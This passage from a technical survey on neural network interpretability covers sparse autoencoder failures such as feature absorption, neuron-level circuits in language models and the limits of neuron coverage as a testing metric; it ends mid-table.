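Feature absorption is more harmful because it makes a feature's label wrong. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed how it arises when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with a separate feature for each concept has to activate both on that word. It can use one fewer activation by tilting the "short" direction to include "starts with S" and leaving the "starts with S" feature off for that word. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, the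 activations of separate features sum to 2, while the tilted feature needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, for the same perfect reconstruction.

They confirmed this on artificial data with four concepts, represented by perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general one stopped responding whenever both were present. The layer had far more dimensions than concepts, so superposition can't have caused the error, which came from the sparsity penalty alone.

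Absorption also happens in real models. In an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had much effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. No SAE feature matched an ordinary linear probe at identifying first letters.

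Sparsity can also merge specific concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this is the cheaper solution. Suppose k related concepts are present, such as apple, banana and pear, and each differs from their shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. If every active feature costs λ, separate features cost kλ. A single fruit feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα². The single feature is cheaper when

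λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three fruits, the threshold is 1.5α². On artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings tested.

### What a good reconstruction can hide

A dictionary that fails to reconstruct part of the activations is incomplete, even if every label is right. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it got from the MLP. With their largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

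In larger models, the usual measure of reconstruction can be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in which a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. The cause was "massive activations", extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few words. An SAE that rebuilds this direction accurately can score well overall even if it misses much of the remaining variance. Across the models, standard SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE missed 33% of it but still explained 99.96% of the variance overall.

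The dominant direction also made dictionaries hard to reproduce. An SAE can rebuild it from many combinations of features, and the TopK rule doesn't favor any of them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training run, whereas around half of all features did. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models recurred. Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44% to 68% of features recurred, so a large share of the features an SAE learns still depends on its random starting point.

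Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions, either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and a TopK SAE recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them and another kind recovered three out of 3,200. Recovery therefore depends heavily on both the data and the sparsity rule. The test was hard, with 32 directions per dimension, and nobody knows whether real layers are as crowded.

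### Features that miss their own concept

The texts that activate a feature don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. To find such failures, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten more like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use a label for the feature, so a badly worded label can't cause a low score.

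Most features in a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma-2-2B, usually responded to the new texts. But of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Human raters confirmed that the new texts were good matches, judging 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

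Larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average, scoring 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. Absorption is one likely reason, since a larger dictionary has more specific features that can activate in place of general ones. The averages include only common features that still responded to shortened examples. These criteria excluded 79% of features in the largest dictionaries, so the averages provide little information about rare concepts.

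In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether features make better inputs for a probe than raw activations. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page, and trained probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers. They mainly compared these probes with logistic regression on the whole activation vector, the linear probe from the previous section. They expected features to help most when data was poor, so they also tested small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data.

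On average, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in each of these settings. With plenty of clean data, they beat the best of five standard methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. Adding them to the standard methods and always choosing whichever did best on validation data would not have improved the results.

A single feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text. On text translated into French it scored 0.64, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The label was accurate for the English examples but too broad.

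This is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that researchers can already label, but weaker evidence about whether the features correspond to real concepts. A probe on the whole layer can use any direction and learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while the SAE is trained without labels and loses some information. SAE features can still help researchers find things they weren't looking for. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice sentences with wrong labels. They later found that logistic regression would have led them to the same discovery, although the feature classified the mislabelled sentences better.

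### Addition as a lookup table

Transcoders can describe a computation accurately and still miss how the network does it. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues gave the example of addition. Their transcoders had split it into many features, each handling one specific case, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Covering every pair of final digits this way takes up to 100 features.

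Other research suggests that language models use a more compact method, arranging numbers in a geometric pattern. Suppose the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, so that 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180, where 5, the last digit of 15, sits. Adding angles works for all 100 pairs of digits. A transcoder has trouble expressing this rule because each of its features can only add a fixed direction to the output, in varying amounts.

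Lindsey and colleagues proposed replacing these features with small matrices, each active on only some inputs. In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest model built this way had lower error than equally sparse transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In another model, larger transcoders responded less like the original layer to small changes in the input than smaller ones did. The results were preliminary, and some of the matrices were hard to interpret.

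### Concepts that lie on curves

The circle of digits is an example of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found several in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a loop, and years, ages, temperatures and colours lay on smooth shapes where similar values were close together. The shapes affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved an activation vector from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions changed gradually too.

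A dictionary can capture such a shape with a small group of features that are active together, like coordinates on a map, or tile it with features that each cover one stretch, such as one feature per day. Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE on Llama and found a wasteful mixture of the two, which they called dilution. Many partly redundant features overlapped along each shape, and rebuilding the shape took far more features than it had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so repeated every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

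The curvature of a representation helps explain why an SAE can tile it with features that each cover a short stretch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that one ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else only if a single flat cut can do so. If temperatures lay on a straight line, no single cut could separate 20 degrees from both colder and hotter values, but if they lie on an arc, a cut can separate a short stretch anywhere along it. An SAE can then learn a feature for "about 20 degrees" that looks like a separate concept, although the network represents temperature as a continuous quantity.

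This would explain some of the other problems. Two training runs can divide the same curve at different points, so their features won't match even if both sets describe it correctly. A larger dictionary can cut the curve into shorter pieces, which looks like feature splitting. Bhalla and colleagues tried to regroup the pieces by checking which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. They recovered the shapes for temperature and colour, and discovered one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions didn't work, because neighbouring pieces of a curve needn't have similar directions. They regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

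Manifolds weaken the idea that every concept has its own direction, but not the broader view that concepts are patterns across neurons. A position on the loop of weekdays takes at least two coordinates to describe, and each coordinate can involve many neurons. Bhalla and colleagues treat a single direction as the simplest manifold, a straight line from the origin. They also compare tiling to how populations of neurons in the brain represent a quantity, with each neuron responding to a limited range. Hinton and colleagues' coarse coding, with its overlapping zones, works the same way.

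The failures of SAEs don't favour single neurons by default either. MLP neurons could also tile a curve, with each one covering a stretch. Absorption appeared in artificial data where every concept had its own direction, so it isn't evidence against such directions in real networks. But the failures do remove an argument that the distributed view seemed to gain in 2023, namely that a network's true concepts are the dictionary's features and not its neurons. Whether learned features describe a network better than its neurons has to be tested case by case, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that every new dictionary method should include that comparison.

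## How much of a language model's behaviour can be explained neuron by neuron?

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, so explaining its behaviour neuron by neuron is practical only if each behaviour depends on a small number of them. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of internal parts that still produces the behaviour after they fix every other part at its average value. Most recent circuits consist of SAE or transcoder features because researchers expected circuits of neurons to be far too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper from the AI lab Transluce, tests that expectation.

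### Two hundred neurons for "has" or "have"

The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers paired each sentence with a version that switched the subject between singular and plural. They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of each for finding a circuit and 40 new pairs for testing it.

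They measured the model's preference by its margin m, which is its raw score for the correct verb form minus its raw score for the wrong one. They then computed two numbers for each circuit:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

"With only the circuit" means every other neuron stays at its average activation, and "with nothing" means every neuron does. The attention layers, which carry information between words, keep running. Suppose the margin is 5 for the whole model and 1 with nothing. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the circuit's completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name,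 a completeness of 0.

Earlier comparisons underrated neurons partly because they used the MLP's output instead of the neurons themselves. Each of the output's 4,096 coordinates mixes all 14,336 neurons, and no nonlinearity acts on the coordinates separately to make them a privileged basis. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. SAE features still had a slight advantage, which disappeared when the researchers chose the neurons with a better method, RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The number of different neurons may be lower, since a neuron that matters at two words counts twice. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits of neurons were also far smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and came close to those of SAE features.

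### How RelP chooses neurons

Ablating neurons one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs for each sentence. RelP instead estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record all its activations.
2. Treat three things as constants at their recorded values: how much information attention carries from each word to each other word, the factor that rescales the numbers entering each layer, and the factor by which each neuron's nonlinearity shrinks its input. This leaves only sums and products.
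3. Work backwards from the margin to find its gradient for each neuron, which is how much the margin would change per unit of change in that neuron's activation.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the sentence and on its counterpart.

The neurons with the highest average scores form the circuit. The usual alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences. It took ten backward passes per example in this study, compared with one for RelP.

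Step 3 needs a correction because Llama's neurons are gated. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, puts one through a nonlinearity and multiplies the results. If the two factors are 3 and 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives a credit of 3 × 2 = 6 for the first and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second, so the total credit is 12. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, which brings the total back to 6.

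The researchers tested every circuit on the original model, without the constants from step 2. A poor approximation could therefore make RelP choose worse neurons, but it couldn't make a bad circuit look good.

A list of neurons doesn't explain how they work together, so the researchers also looked for the important connections between them. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. Nobody can read a diagram that large, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

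### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The researchers also studied questions that take two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, RelP found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five likeliest next words. (The researchers had excluded 12 others by hand.)

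An automated system had already written descriptions of the model's neurons. The researchers picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had found the same six groups in a different model, using learned features.

To test these labels, the researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their label, while the "state" group didn't change it. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

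So some neurons have a readable role that the model uses. But the 23 neurons in the story are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers selected them because they were easy to describe. The other 234 also passed the threshold, and the story leaves out what they contribute.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) finds that many features match individual neurons in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A transcoder can learn any directions that help it imitate an MLP layer, so we would expect few matches if neurons were arbitrary units.

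The paper calls a feature a "neuron feature" if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as one neuron. Both overlaps must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. This is a demanding test, since two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically overlap by about 0.02. Different input directions make a gated neuron's activation strongly positive or strongly negative, so the paper treats each neuron as two units. The table shows results for a layer two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

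| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active so often that they account for most activations. In the other model families, their share of activations ranged from 38% to 65%. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size, but this partly reflects the set-up, because larger models have more neurons per layer while all four dictionaries have about 262,000 features.

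Neuron features were also much more reproducible than other features. The researchers trained two transcoders, each with about 256,000 features, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. Roughly 89% of neuron features had a close match in the other run, compared with about 3% of the rest. However, training had barely moved many of the other features from their random starting directions, which may be why they weren't reproducible. A different type of transcoder had a substantial number of reproducible features that matched no neuron, and the paper doesn't explain what those are.

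A further test compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in their input. The similarity between the two responses was about 0.3. Using only the transcoder features that copied neurons gave about the same figure, while using only the other features gave about 0.05. The transcoder's modest resemblance to the layer therefore came almost entirely from the features that copied neurons.

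### Where neurons do worse

The clearest weakness of neurons is in detecting word pairs. The researchers tested 1,500 common pairs, such as "public health", in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. For each pair, they found the neuron and the transcoder feature that detected it best, then checked whether the text that activated each most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder features and for none with neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%.

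The neurons still carry the information jointly. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, a probe using one neuron scored 0.89 at detecting a word pair, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe using eight neurons scored 0.99, as did a single transcoder feature. We would expect this if word pairs are patterns over several neurons. But whether a transcoder has a feature for each pair also depends on how researchers train it. An ordinary transcoder for Qwen matched only 2.6% of pairs, although it detected them about as accurately as the one that matched 21.7%.

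Neurons did better with broader concepts. On the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used to test sparse autoencoders, the best single neuron beat the best single dictionary feature on 70 to 87 tasks, depending on the model.

Neuron features are also scarce in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from near zero in the first layers to over half by the middle layers. The researchers suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

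Even in later layers, neurons are easy to interpret only when they are highly active. In one test, a language model saw ten texts for each of two units, either neurons or transcoder features, and had to decide which unit another text belonged to. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole range. Some neurons in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues were also easy to interpret only when highly active.

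### Six neurons after "an"

For both the agreement test and the Dallas question, researchers started with a behaviour they had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B without choosing a behaviour first. They ran the model on ten million pieces of text and recorded the five neurons in each layer that seemed to influence the next word most. They then linked neurons that appeared together much more often than chance would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into "communities" of up to 128.

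A community passed the test if, on new text, setting its activations to zero changed the model's prediction a lot and setting those of the other neurons in the same layers to zero changed it little. A few neurons that matter for almost every prediction were never set to zero. The change was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

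One community of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping the six, along with four of the always-important neurons, and removing the other 86,000 or so in those layers gave a median divergence of 0.053.

Shilov and colleagues then tried every combination of the six on 100 texts, with the other neurons in those layers still removed.

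| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. The same problem could explain why Gurnee and colleagues saw so little effect when they ablated neurons for facts about people one at a time. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

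Across ten million new texts, at least one community passed the tests for 10.3% of predictions, compared with 3% for random groups. This count is lenient because it includes predictions where the community accounts for only one layer's contribution. When a community had to cover at least 12 layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. But the method misses groups that work across several words and has difficulty placing neurons that belong to more than one group, so these figures aren't an upper limit.

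The communities also cover some kinds of behaviour much better than others. About 42% of those that Shilov and colleagues classified complete common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% make particular words less likely. Only 4% retrieve information or compute something, including some for addition and multiplication.

### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can also make neurons easier to interpret by changing how they train the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to write Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

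On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. In one task, the model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It needed only two neurons from the first MLP layer. One was positive for either kind of opening mark, and the other was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determined the closing mark. The full circuit had 12 parts and nine connections.

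Another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average. When they tried long lists, the model closed nested lists incorrectly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A description of a few internal parts led directly to this test, but only because the researchers considered how strong the signal was, which determined the measured depth, and not just whether it was present.

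Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether even single weights have an interpretable role. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where in the text the removal affected performance. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance on new text and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

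These sparse models show that a network can have more readable neurons if its training favours them, but they are weak evidence about the networks people use. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. On harder tasks, even the sparse models spread some concepts over several parts that also did other jobs.

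### How many neurons a whole prediction takes

The 200 neurons in the agreement circuit explain why the model assigns a higher probability to one verb form than to another. They don't have to explain why it predicts a verb at all, because the other neurons, fixed at their average activations, can still provide the information that the sentences have in common. Preserving the model's whole prediction takes many more neurons.

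*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested how well Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predicts text using only its most active neurons. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many blocks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks of each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

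That result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept rose about twentyfold, to about 287,000 for every token, because the largest model has many more neurons (62 layers of 21,504).

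Both studies kept the most active neurons, which aren't necessarily the ones that affect the prediction most, so a method like RelP might find smaller sets. Even so, one contrast took 200 neurons and a whole prediction took hundreds of thousands, so a small circuit can leave out much of what produces a prediction.

### One neuron per concept, or a pattern?

The size of a 200-neuron circuit doesn't show how many neurons each concept takes. The model has to detect the subject's number, carry it past other nouns and choose a verb form, so the circuit could contain 200 concepts with one neuron each or 20 concepts with ten each. The circuit should be much smaller if all it needed was one neuron for "plural subject". It is also only a small part of the layer's 459,000 neurons, which shouldn't be enough if the concept were spread over all of them.

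The neurons in the agreement circuit vary in how specific they are. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, which is close to a single concept. Another activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A third activates positively at the end of pairs of names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negatively on plural forms in other languages. This pattern looks most like a sparse distributed representation, with a few neurons per concept and several concepts per neuron.

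*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, defends the single-neuron view. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, and that most such neurons group related patterns together rather than resulting from superposition. His main evidence is InceptionV1, the image classifier that Elhage and colleagues had cited in support of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If that holds up, a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason the original network was hard to interpret.

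Another defence is to look at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

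Someone who favours distributed representations can accept all of this. The "John" neuron has one effect, but its activation alone doesn't show whether the text is about passwords or the Bible, so the model needs other neurons to tell them apart. Researchers also traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that removing the matching transcoder features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Both sides can cite the addition result. The group is tiny and its neurons have regular, readable responses, but they encode numbers jointly as positions in repeating cycles, and no single neuron holds the answer.

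The two sides therefore disagree less about the measurements than about what counts as a unit. In practice, the choice of unit can depend on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

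Most of this evidence comes from ordinary text or simple templates. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire studies, points out that a main reason to look inside models is to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. A neuron with one clear role on common text may have another on rare inputs, and a tester would need to find those inputs to see it.

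## Does counting activated neurons show how thoroughly a network has been tested?

Testers of ordinary software look for untested behaviour by measuring code coverage, which is how much of a program their tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that have run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at decision points, such as the two sides of an "if", that the tests have reached. Some safety standards set a minimum. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites one that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels.

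Tests can't reveal a mistake in an instruction they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence that the testing was thorough. For example, a program might set x to 1, change x to 0 if the user ticks a first box, and then divide 10 by x if the user ticks a second box. If one test ticks only the first box and another ticks only the second, together they run every instruction and reach both outcomes of both decisions. Neither test finds the crash, which happens only when the user ticks both boxes.

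### Treating neurons like instructions

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Code coverage itself is of little use there, because a network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever its input. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore compared neurons to instructions, since both turn the output of earlier steps into input for later ones. A neuron counts as covered once its activation passes a threshold t:

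neuron coverage = (neurons with an activation above t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The paper's printed formula counts a neuron only if every test input activates it, but the method actually counts a neuron if at least one input does. In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%.

The comparison makes most sense for a neuron that outputs exactly zero on every test. The next layer multiplies that neuron's outgoing weights by zero every time, so none of those tests can reveal a mistake in the weights.

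Pei and colleagues also used coverage to generate tests. Their program took several networks trained for the same task and altered an input step by step to increase this sum:

(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (one network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the activation of a neuron not yet covered)

The first two terms push one network to disagree with the rest, and the third raises coverage. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left on a photographed road, but turned right, into the guard rail, when the photograph was slightly darker. These errors don't show how much coverage contributed, because the search for disagreement would find errors by itself. Pei and colleagues also warned that high coverage alone may not reveal many errors.

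Neuron coverage would miss the error in one of their own examples. They imagined a network that has one neuron for noses and another for red, and that mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, so if both have already been tested, adding the clown does not increase coverage. The error depends on the two neurons activating together, like the crash with two ticked boxes.

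### Finer ways to count

Ma and colleagues still measured coverage by neuron, but recorded more than whether each neuron's activation passed a threshold. They first ran the training data through the network to find each neuron's lowest and highest activation. The table gives four of their criteria for a network with n neurons.

| Criterion | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections reached by at least one test, after dividing each neuron's training range into k equal sections | sections reached / (k × n) |
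| Boundary coverage | Neurons that tests push above or below their training range | (neurons above + neurons below) / 2n |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons that tests push above their training range | neurons above / n |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test | such neurons / n |

Suppose a neuron's activation ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5. Tests that produce 1, 1.5 and 7 reach the first and fourth sections, so the neuron's multisection coverage is 40%. A test that produces 12 counts towards boundary and strong activation coverage but doesn't change multisection coverage.

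*DeepGauge*'s main evidence comes from adding adversarial examples to ordinary test images. For LeNet-4, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, adding one kind of adversarial example raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%, and coverage of 10,000 sections per neuron from 39.7% to 52.3%. Ma and colleagues took such increases as a sign that tests with higher coverage are more likely to find defects. But the enlarged test suite had twice as many images, and they didn't check how much the same number of new ordinary images would have raised coverage.

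### Full coverage from one concept in five

Neuron coverage can be misleading. In the example of two neurons that store five concepts in a pentagon, concept B, at 72 degrees, gives activations of 0.31 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.25, testing B alone covers both neurons and leaves the other four concepts untested.

| Concepts tested, one at a time | Share of concepts tested | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
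| B | 1 of 5 | 100% |
| A, D and E | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| A, B, C, D and E | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The suite with three concepts scores lower than the suite with one, because A, D and E all leave neuron 2 at zero or below. None of these suites tests A and C in combination, which the network misclassifies as B. Adding that combination to the first or third suite would reveal the error but wouldn't change the score.

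Finer sections don't solve the problem if concepts vary in strength. A and C together put neuron 1 at 0.19 and neuron 2 at 0.59. E at a strength of 0.62 also puts neuron 1 at 0.19, and C alone also puts neuron 2 at 0.59. The network reads both inputs correctly. A tester who has tried them has already covered the sections that A and C reach together, however narrow those sections are.

Neuron coverage also ignores the effect of inactive neurons. Pei and colleagues assumed that a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on later neurons. A zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums, but adding nothing can change the result. Suppose a later neuron has a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 on the first neuron. It outputs 1 when the first neuron is at 0, and 0 when the first neuron is at 1. The skin-lesion classifier that Hesse and colleagues studied wrongly treated the absence of a coloured patch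 as a sign of cancer. If every test image included the patch, the tests could activate every neuron that responds to it without revealing this mistake. Neuron coverage is like checking that each "if" condition in a program has been true at least once, without checking that it has also been false.

### Nearly full after a hundred images

If a few ordinary inputs give full coverage, testers can't use the score to decide whether to keep testing. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) rescaled the activations in each layer of eight image networks to run from 0 to 1, then measured the coverage that 100 random images gave in each network.

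| Threshold | Average coverage from 100 images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% |

At a threshold of 0, four of the eight networks had neuron coverage of 95% or 96%. This isn't surprising, because each neuron has to be active only once to count. If every neuron were active on a random 10% of inputs, 25 inputs would cover 93% of the neurons and 44 would cover 99%.

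A higher threshold leaves more room for the count to rise, but it also weakens the reason for counting. The argument about untested weights applies only to neurons that are always at zero, because a neuron at 0.4 still uses its outgoing weights. The comparison with code gives no reason to count a neuron as running at 0.5 but not at 0.4. Whether the same 100 images look like a thorough test can therefore depend on the threshold the tester chooses.

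### What happened when researchers raised coverage

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers in this field. Researchers in this field assume that tests which explore more of a network's behaviour are more likely to find errors. The review lists the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption by raising coverage on purpose. They started with sets of 100 images, balanced across the possible answers, and altered them with two standard attack methods until the network made mistakes. They modified the attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activation evenly over a layer, which switches on neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites. They calculated how coverage correlated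 with three qualities of a suite, for different networks, attacks and thresholds.

| Quality | Measure | Strong correlations in the hoped-for direction | Correlations in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | Share of altered images that the network got wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Two automatic scores for how realistic the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
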